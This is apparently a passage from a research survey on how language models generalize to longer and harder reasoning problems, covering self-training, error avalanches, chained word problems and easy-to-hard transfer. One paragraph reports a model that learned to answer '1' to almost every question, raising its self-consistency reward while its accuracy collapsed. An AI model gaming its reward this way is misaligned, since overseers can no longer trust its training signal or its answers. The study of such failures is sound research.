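To find out why a trace is too short, we can first check its steps. If they are correct, we block the end token and let the same model continue. We end the continued trace at a point we can identify without knowing the answer, such as the first state that meets the task's end condition. If the model reaches the right answer, its only mistake was stopping too early. If it repeats itself or makes errors, it also has a problem with the steps, though the LSTM experiments show that training on the end token can cause such errors. We could also use this test to check whether the reasoning models that wrote less on the largest puzzles could have continued with correct moves.

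He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, ran a version of this test on mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, got 236 of 500 problems wrong. A copy of the model that could see a reference solution solved 210 of these, and in 93 of them the original answer was shorter than the copy's. The researchers removed the end token from those 93 answers and let the copy continue. It wrote more in 51 cases and reached the right answer in 34. They take this as direct evidence that the original answers stopped too early. But the copy could see the solution, so the test doesn't show that the original model could have finished the work.

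They also found the opposite failure in models trained to imitate such a copy, where some answers repeated the same passages until they reached the token limit. To fix this, they trained the choice between stopping and continuing separately from the choice of the next word, and lowered the probability of repeated passages. Average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 1.3 to 4.8 percentage points higher than with the original training method, and the smallest model gained the most.

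When a trace runs too long, we can insert the token that closes the reasoning and see whether the model already has the answer. *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) tested four reasoning models on five benchmarks and found that they sometimes kept reasoning in the answer itself, then wrote the closing token again. This extra text was longer when the inserted token had cut off more reasoning. A correct answer after a forced stop may therefore come from reasoning the model did afterward.

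## Training on progressively longer traces

A model trained on traces of up to ten steps can learn to stop at the tenth, and only longer traces can correct it. For arithmetic, a program can write them. For problems that nobody can solve, the model has to supply them itself, which is possible if it gets many instances slightly beyond its training range right. Researchers call the procedure self-training or self-improvement:

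1. Train a model on easy instances with correct answers.
2. Give it slightly harder instances and collect its answers.
3. Discard the answers that are probably wrong, using tests that don't require knowing the right ones.
4. Train on the remaining answers together with the original data, then return to step 2 with harder instances.

People label only the instances in the first step, but someone must still be able to generate new problems and rank them by difficulty.

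### Sums, strings and mazes

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* applied this procedure to transformers with 14 million parameters and no position encoding. In most tasks, each round made the problems one digit, symbol or move longer and added 50,000 examples labeled by the model.

| Task | Hardest labeled instances | Hardest instances solved | Filter | Written-out steps |
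|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, ones digit first | 16 digits | 100 digits | none | no |
| Copying or reversing a string | 10 symbols | 120 symbols | none | no |
| Addition in the usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | length | no |
| Multiplication | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | length and voting | yes |
| Finding the path through a maze | 9 moves | 30 moves | voting | the path itself |

Only multiplication used a chain of thought in the usual sense. The model multiplied the first number by each digit of the second and kept a running total. The researchers report that models trained on multiplication without these steps do too poorly on slightly longer problems for self-training to begin. The addition and string results show that the procedure can help a model solve longer problems, but not that it can extend a chain of thought.

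The length filter worked because most wrong answers to longer problems were too short, often with steps missing. For multiplication, it discarded any answer more than ten tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. For voting, the researchers trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. Accuracy on six-digit by six-digit problems was nearly perfect with both filters, compared with only 13.7% after seven rounds with no filter.

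In the mazes, voting did about as well as a program that followed each path to check it. Voting helped less in multiplication when all five models trained on the same self-made labels, possibly because their mistakes became more alike.

The models also got better at generalizing as the rounds went on, so later rounds could add several lengths at once. As a result, going from 5 × 5 to 10 × 10 digits took 19 rounds instead of 41. However, the researchers chose the new lengths by measuring accuracy against known answers, which would be impossible for problems that nobody can solve.

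A weak model may not improve at all. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained Google's Gemma models without outside labels on logic puzzles about two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy went from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4-billion-parameter model's rose by almost a third. The paper estimates that a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on this task to improve.

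*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can keep improving by training on its own answers when an outside check removes the wrong ones. A better model produces more answers that pass, so the next round has more training data. In this analysis, raising the difficulty gradually gives better guarantees than training on a fixed mixture of difficulties if the starting model is good enough, there are enough samples, and the gaps between levels are moderate. Even then, the guaranteed accuracy levels off below 100%.

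### Error avalanches

Without a reliable check, the same loop can multiply mistakes. Training on a wrong label changes the model that generates the next round's labels, so the error can spread beyond the single answer that a wrong step in a trace would affect. The self-training study calls the resulting collapse an error avalanche.

Suppose, for illustration, that the added length causes new errors in 0.5% of the labels each round, and that each wrong label leads to b wrong labels in the next round. If the current error rate is e, the next round's error rate is 0.5% + b × e.

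| Round | b = 0.8 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 56.7% |

If b is below 1, the error rate levels off, here at 2.5%. If b is above 1, the early rounds look harmless but the later ones fail. In real training, b isn't constant. When the researchers added artificial errors to the labels for addition, the models tolerated them up to a threshold and collapsed above it. The threshold was higher after 20 rounds than after five.

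The kind of error mattered as well as the number of errors. The models still did well when random numbers of the right length replaced up to 80% of the newest labels. Missing digits and digits that were off by one, which are typical of the models' own mistakes, did more damage. Labels written by a model also did more damage than randomly corrupted labels with the same overall accuracy. This is likely because random errors contain no pattern to learn, while a model can learn a consistent wrong rule from its own errors.

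In later rounds, the models became less accurate on the problems they had mislabeled, because they kept training on the wrong answers. Producing five times as many unfiltered labels per round made the results worse.

### Doubling the length in each round

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* proves that self-training can avoid an avalanche of errors under favorable conditions. On the LEGO task with permutations, training at one length guarantees correct answers at up to twice that length. A model trained on two-step problems can therefore label four-step problems correctly, and training on those lets it label eight-step problems. After nine rounds of training, including the first on two-step problems, the model can solve problems with 1,024 steps. The process can continue until the problems use up all the available names for states.

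Training at each new length restores the attention lost to the extra rules. The feedforward network already computes the update correctly, because it learned to do so from true labels before self-training began. The proof uses the same simplified one-layer model as the paper's first theorem, and the model labels each problem with its most likely answers.

Under these assumptions, the labels a model makes for itself are almost always correct, so the proof doesn't need to account for errors building up. The proof shows how a model can extend a correct step to longer texts, but not how it could recover from a step it learned incorrectly.

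In the S5 experiment, the researchers first trained the model on five-step problems with true labels, then on its own traces of 10, 20 and 40 steps. The final model wrote nearly perfect traces of up to 160 steps, about the same limit as the model for the easier dial task. That is four times the last training length, more than the guaranteed doubling.

### Chaining problems with known answers

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) also started from easy problems but avoided labels made by the model itself. They joined GSM8K word problems into chains in which each problem needs the previous answer. In one example, someone earns $12 an hour for 50 minutes of babysitting, so the first answer is 10. In the second problem, a wallet costs ten times that amount. The buyer has half the price and receives $15 and $30 from relatives, so she is $5 short. That 5 becomes the number of pages in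 the third problem, where a man writes a letter of that length to each of two friends twice a week, or 1,040 pages a year.

Each short problem turns its input into a single correct answer, which becomes the next problem's input, so the short problems determine the final label. One way to build such a chain is to keep every number the same but describe it using the previous answer. If the first answer is 10, for example, a price of $100 becomes "ten times the first answer", and the recorded answers remain valid. Another way is to put in a new number and recalculate the answer. For example, if a problem about a three-page letter has a recorded answer of 624, changing the letter to five pages changes the answer to 1,040. This second method, which Motwani and colleagues used for GSM8K, requires a known way to calculate each answer. The label of a long chain is correct if the solutions to its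 parts are correct, whether or not the model can solve the chain.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, was trained by reinforcement learning on chains of one to five problems, with rewards based only on the final answer. The table gives accuracy by the number of problems in the chain. The four training methods used equal amounts of computation.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
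|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| Chains of five | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% |

Training on short chains first helps because a model that almost never solves a long chain almost never earns a reward. If it gets each problem in a chain right half the time, it solves a chain of ten about once in 1,000 attempts. Practice on shorter chains helps it succeed more often at the next length. Motwani and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when training directly on full-length chains, but only linearly when the length increases gradually.

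The trained model was still far from reliable. It solved 86.0% of single problems, so if its errors were independent it would solve 47% of five-problem chains, but it solved 9.8%. The difficulty of keeping track of earlier results may explain part of the gap, and the substituted numbers may also make later problems less familiar.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks.

| Test | Before training | Trained on single problems | Trained on longer chains |
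|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 69.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.5% |
| Propositional logic | 22.9% | 12.4% | 47.1% |
| Long documents (LongBench-v2) | 35.0% | 35.3% | 37.9% |

The AIME score doubled, but on 30 problems that is a rise from about 1.5 correct answers to about three. Accuracy fell from 3.7% to 2.6% in geometry and from 76.2% to 74.9% on a task based on the Game of Life.

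### Building labels from the model's own answers

If the short problems have no known answers either, the model can solve the parts of a longer problem, and a fixed rule can combine its answers into a label for the whole. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works. A combined label can be wrong only if the model gets a part wrong or the rule combines correct parts incorrectly. The labels' error rate is therefore at most the sum of the rates of these two errors. If that sum is below the model's error rate on the whole problem, the combined labels are more accurate than the model's direct answers.

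Shin and colleagues joined routes through single rooms into routes through as many as 13 rooms, and found that the results depended heavily on the first model's accuracy. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on the larger grids, while one that started at 79.9% reached 19.4%.

Shin and colleagues' addition experiment shows how a rule can fail even when every part is right. The rule splits 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then joins the results into 33105. The correct answer is 3405, because the 1 in 105 should be carried into the 33. When they discarded all such cases, self-training worked again, and the model could even solve sums that needed this kind of carry.

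Filtering did not help in the same way on a task about the longest run of a repeated symbol. The string 01111 has a run of four ones and 11200 has a run of two, but the joined string has a run of six. The rule takes the longer of the two runs and answers four. Discarding these cases removes the wrong labels, but then no remaining example has a run longer than the longest run in either part. Accuracy fell almost to zero when the joined run was three symbols longer than that, but the model's high overall accuracy hid this failure.

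Training on imperfect labels can still help if reinforcement learning with correct rewards follows. On chains of five string operations, a model trained only with reinforcement learning never produced a correct answer, so it had nothing to learn from. After brief training on combined labels, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with reinforcement learning.

### When the models agree on a wrong answer

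For oversight, the main question is whether correct labels for easy problems lead to correct labels in later rounds. Suppose five models are each right on 80% of the next round's problems, and an answer becomes a label only if at least four agree on it. If their errors are independent, about 99% of the accepted labels are correct, even if wrong models always give the same wrong answer. But if all five give the same wrong answers on the same 20% of problems, every vote is unanimous and 20% of the labels are wrong.

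This can happen even with perfect training labels. In parity, if no easy string contains more than one 1, all five models can learn the same wrong update. They would then agree on wrong traces for longer strings, and those traces would also pass the length filter because they would have the right length.

Shared errors are also more likely to decide the vote on hard problems. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Training on such an answer makes the model give it more often, which strengthens the majority in the next vote.

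*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes an extreme case. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and ended up answering "1" to almost every question. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that training was more stable when the labels came from a fixed earlier version of the model. Using fixed labels breaks the feedback loop but leaves the earlier version's mistakes in the labels.

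There is also good evidence that majority labels can work despite many errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the weight changes that majority labels and correct labels would produce in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems, the average changes pointed in almost exactly the same direction. Each update combines many problems, so unrelated errors largely cancel. Reversing 30% of the correct rewards at random also preserved the direction, but reversing the same share by a single rule, which penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, destroyed it.

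Wilson and colleagues conclude that self-made labels can replace verification when errors are specific to individual problems, but not when they share a pattern. If a model learns a step incorrectly, its errors share a pattern, because it repeats the mistake whenever it uses that step. Agreement between models doesn't show which kind of error they are making. People can test for shared errors by keeping problems with known answers at every level of difficulty that people can still solve. Beyond those levels, an avalanche of errors could begin without any change in the models' agreement.

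## Problems for which no step is given

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers already knew which step the model had to repeat. But in research, working out what to do next can take most of the effort. A problem can be harder than the ones in training for three reasons, and repetition alone addresses only one of them.

| Why the problem is harder | Example | What repeating a learned step achieves |
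|---|---|---|
| It needs more repetitions | Adding 100 numbers after practice with ten | Solves it, if the other conditions hold |
| Its individual steps are harder | Following a proof that uses an unfamiliar theorem | Nothing, unless the model can split the step into ones it knows |
| The next step is unknown | Finding the proof | Nothing, unless the model can try the options and recognize a good one |

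A model can sometimes replace a hard or unknown step with more repetitions of an easy one. Splitting 7 × 26 into one-digit products replaces a hard step, and the Sudoku search replaces an unknown one. But a search can take far too many steps, and it needs some way to recognize a solution.

### Countdown and looking ahead

In the number game Countdown, the player must reach a target by combining the given numbers with +, −, × and ÷, using each once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one solution is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) counts at most 2,304 essentially different expressions for four numbers and about 2.5 million for six. Each operation is easy, so the difficulty is in choosing which ones to use.

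Park and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on puzzles with three or four numbers. They mainly rewarded correct final expressions. They then sampled 32 answers to each test puzzle. The table shows the results for the largest model.

| Numbers in the puzzle | Solved at least once in 32 tries, before training | Solved at least once, after training | Average accuracy after training | Solved in all 32 tries |
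|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 36% | 98% | 86% | 61% |
| 5 | 8% | 75% | 46% | 15% |
| 6 | 2% | 45% | 17% | 2% |

The training clearly carried over to larger puzzles. The 45% figure is useful in Countdown because anyone can check 32 answers with simple arithmetic, but the 17% figure matters more for a problem whose answers nobody can check.

The two figures also show that some six-number puzzles are much harder than others. If the model had the same 17% chance on every puzzle, it would solve 99.7% of them at least once in 32 tries, but it solved no more than half.

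Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the structure of the solutions. For example, 8, 8, 3 and 3 can make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model writing this answer starts by dividing by something it has yet to write, and the useful intermediate value, 1/3, does not look like progress toward 24. The table shows how often expressions of each shape were correct when a model wrote them for a four-number puzzle.

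| Final operation | Numbers on its left and right | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 3 and 1 | 77% | 83% |
| Division | 2 and 2 | 88% | 91% |
| Division | 1 and 3 | 61% | 80% |
| Subtraction | 3 and 1 | 81% | 84% |
| Subtraction | 2 and 2 | 92% | 90% |
| Subtraction | 1 and 3 | 73% | 86% |

Expressions with two numbers on each side are easier partly because they are less deeply nested. The other shapes are equally deep, so comparing them isolates the effect of having to look ahead. When three numbers came on the right, the smallest model did much worse, while the largest did only slightly worse on division and slightly better on subtraction.

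Park and colleagues call this a fundamental barrier for models that write from left to right, but judging by these figures, it seems to be a weakness that shrinks as models get larger. The models could also reason before answering, so they did not have to write the division before working out the bracket. Models trained on worked solutions learned the shapes in a different order, so the difficulty depends on the training method as well as the task.

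The same researchers found a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean. Of the proofs that split into two parts, 35% in the supervised training data had most of the work in the second part, compared with 29% in the model's output after reinforcement learning. The researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so this is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the shift.

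Reinforcement learning did more than teach models to repeat familiar patterns. When Park and colleagues removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from training, the smallest model still learned to use them. The original model could already write such expressions, but rarely for the right puzzle.

### Practice on single operations and on chains

A model that gets better at one operation does not necessarily get better at long sequences of operations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five data structures, which are standard ways of organizing data in a program. The simplest is a numbered list. Inserting 4 at position 2, counting from 0, turns the list 1, 2, 3 into 1, 2, 4, 3. If the sequence continues by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1,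 the list becomes 2, 5, 4, 3.

Two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct received the same number of reinforcement learning steps, one on single operations and the other on chains. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

| Type of chain | After practice on single operations | After practice on chains |
|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | marginal gains | clear gains |
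| Insertions and deletions mixed | little or no gain | clear gains |
| Branches whose results the model must merge | little gain, with accuracy soon near zero | much better, but falling steeply with size |

Practice on chains also preserved or improved accuracy on single operations. In the task with branches, every model was nearly perfect on single operations, so the poor results on whole problems can't be due to a failure to learn them.

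To explain the difference, He and colleagues use the first-error argument again. They bound the failure rate on chains by C × ε, where ε is the error rate on single-operation problems. To find C, we take each situation that can arise in a chain and divide the average number of times it occurs in a correct chain by its share of the single-operation data. C is the largest of these ratios. If a situation occurs once per chain on average but makes up only 0.1% of the data, C is at least 1,000. With an error rate of 0.1% on single operations, the bound on the chain's failure rate is then at least 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

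Transfer from chains to single operations is easier because the first step of a chain is a single-operation problem. If a wrong first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that solves 95% of chains must get at least 95% of first steps right. But the experiments scored only final answers, so they don't show whether the models failed on unfamiliar states or lost track of the state.

Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, that separately learned skills can be combined. They invented thousands of biographies and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions about them. One skill was recalling facts from training, and the other was finding new facts in the prompt. A question that requires both might ask what the business partner of an organization's new chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the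 model has to recall who the partner is and the partner's occupation.

The table shows accuracy on combined questions after supervised training, before any reinforcement learning.

| Supervised training on | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences of familiar relations | Relations absent from the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two skills separately | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 76% | 18% |

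So the skills did not combine by themselves. Cheng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on combined questions, rewarding only correct final answers. The model that had learned the two skills separately improved greatly. The model that had started with supervised training on combined questions barely improved, and it did worse on unfamiliar relations however the researchers divided the combined questions between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

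The studies seem to conflict mostly because their designs differ. The model in the 2025 study was trained on combined questions during reinforcement learning, while the single-operation model in the 2026 study was never trained on chains. The tests also differed, since Cheng and colleagues tested new combinations in questions with two to five relations, whereas He and colleagues tested longer chains. Neither study found that training on isolated skills was enough.

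This suggests that overseers need correct answers to some problems that combine steps, as well as to single steps. Those problems can be fairly short, since practice on chains of 5 to 10 operations helped with longer chains.

### When rewards for answers can teach the steps

Both studies rewarded only final answers during reinforcement learning, so the models had to find useful steps by trial and error. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when this can work. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and assigns the reward.

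The one-layer transformer has to track a state through a list of operations, as in the cup example. It can already apply an operation to a state almost perfectly, but it has to learn which operation in the list comes next. At first it spreads its attention evenly over the list, so on a long problem its final state is close to random. With 1,000 possible states, it earns a reward about once in 1,000 attempts, nearly always by luck, so the rewards are almost unrelated to whether its steps were right.

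Huang and colleagues prove that the model can learn problems up to a fixed length from such rewards. Beyond twice that length, the learning signal at the start of training shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Training on correct traces avoids this, as it did for parity.

A mixture of short and long problems can also get training started. As the model masters one length, it begins to succeed on slightly longer problems for the right reasons. The model progresses fairly smoothly if each length in the mixture is only a few times the previous one, but if the gaps are very large, the reward for the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises suddenly. Huang and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained models on multiplication using different mixtures of lengths.

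*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* reaches a similar conclusion for a task that requires following links. The input contains two separate chains, and the model has to name the end of the chain it starts on. Suppose, for illustration, that at each step the model follows the right link 90% of the time and otherwise jumps at random, which leaves it equally likely to finish at either end. Raising the 90% to 91% increases its success rate by 0.9 percentage points if it starts two links from the end, but by only 0.003 points if it starts 100 links away. The first improvement is much easier to detect during training.

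The paper proves that a simplified transformer learns to follow the links if enough training problems start near the end of the chain. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. The proof assumes the model begins with a slight preference for moving forward. In *h1*, Motwani and colleagues gave their model a similar start by first training it on short chains of word problems.

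The same paper also tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations, where the model had to find the value of one variable. Every test problem had difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at difficulty 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

Training only on very easy problems failed too. In another test, the equations formed a single chain, and the model had to work out where to begin. In 98 of 100 correct solutions, it first traced the chain backward from the requested variable and then calculated forward. Nobody had labeled these steps, so rewards for answers were enough to produce a sensible order of work. But the model's pretraining data probably included similar algebra, so it may not have learned the method from the rewards.

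The negative theorem of Abbe and colleagues about unsupervised scratchpads doesn't apply here, because these models start with part of the procedure already learned.

### Exam problems with the intermediate results supplied

In *Classroom Final Exam*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 449 university homework and exam problems in science, mathematics and engineering to find out what goes wrong on real coursework. The best model they tested in early 2026, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 59.69% of them.

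The instructors' solutions to the problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed were split into short questions with answers. When the model received each question along with all the earlier questions and their answers, its accuracy was usually about 80% to 90%.

Gao and colleagues also gave the model different kinds of help with the whole problem. A list of intermediate questions gives it a plan, and the answers give the states the plan should produce. Adding the answers helped much more than giving the questions alone. One intermediate question with its answer was nearly as useful as a long list of questions without answers.

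They conclude that the model can use correct intermediate results but is less reliable at producing them and carrying them forward. The evidence supports this and suggests that the lack of a plan was not the main obstacle on these problems. But an intermediate answer also reduces the work left to do, and a late one may be close to the final answer.

The claim that individual steps are not the main bottleneck is less convincing. The instructors' solutions to the text-only problems have about 11 steps on average. If a model gets each step right 85% of the time and errors are independent, it gets all 11 right only 17% of the time. Errors on single steps could therefore explain many of the failures, even if combining the steps adds no difficulty. The model's own solutions were also longer than the instructors', which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

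### Easy training data for hard questions

Research on natural questions often defines difficulty by school grade or expert ratings, which don't separate long problems from those that need a new idea. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported unusually strong transfer on such questions. They compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after no training, after training on easy questions and after training on hard ones. Their measure was

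(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

If a model's accuracy on hard problems is 50% without training, 58% after training on easy problems and 60% after training on hard ones, easy training recovers 80% of the gain from hard training. Across science questions, general knowledge and math word problems, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain. The share fell as the gap in difficulty grew. For college science and mathematics questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples in the prompt and 57% with third-grade ones.

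Many of these tests used only ten examples in the prompt, too few to teach a model college physics. Hase and colleagues attribute the results to knowledge and skills the models learned in pretraining, which the easy examples bring out. They also note that the models may have seen some of the test questions in pretraining.

The test closest to repeating a step used GSM8K problems, with two or three steps in the easy set and six to eleven in the hard set. When the researchers fine-tuned the model, transfer looked weaker on these problems than on the other question sets. We would expect the opposite if the strong results came mainly from executing repeated steps better.

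In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used human labels for the three easier levels of the MATH competition problems to train a model that evaluates solutions. They then used this evaluator on the two hardest levels to choose among several solutions or to give rewards in reinforcement learning. The hope is that a model can learn to recognize good reasoning from easy problems and apply that judgment to problems it can't yet solve reliably. If this works, it helps with unknown steps as well as long solutions, because an evaluator can guide a search.

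Later work found less transfer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, rated each question's difficulty by how well thousands of language models had done on it. They divided each of six question sets into ten levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the gap between levels grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before this training.

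Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Kordi and colleagues report the gain from easy training over no training, while Hase and colleagues compare that gain with the gain from hard training. If hard training would add only one percentage point, an easy-training gain of 0.8 points looks weak on the first measure and strong on the second. This difference can't explain the cases where training made models worse. Those might partly reflect small training sets, since a tenth of the GSM8K test set is only about 130 problems.

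Transfer is easier to find when the harder problems are simply larger. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on planning problems with small graphs and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on the larger graphs, and reinforcement learning helped most. Accuracy still fell as the graphs grew.

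If training makes a model execute each step more accurately, even a small improvement should help much more on long problems than on short ones, by the compounding formula. If training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has, the gain need not grow with the number of steps.

Kordi and colleagues measured how the number of steps in a problem's solution correlates with its difficulty for models, which gives a rough idea of where better execution could matter. On GSM8K, the correlation was 0.49, so problems with more steps were generally harder. On MATH, it was −0.08, so the number of steps hardly predicted difficulty. These counts are imprecise because written solutions often skip steps, but repeating steps more reliably is unlikely to be the main reason a model improves on the harder MATH problems. A more plausible reason is that it gets better at recognizing a promising method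 or recalling a relevant fact.

These experiments cannot include unsolved problems, because the researchers need correct answers to score the models. If easy examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has, they will help with an unsolved problem only when that knowledge includes the ideas needed to solve it.
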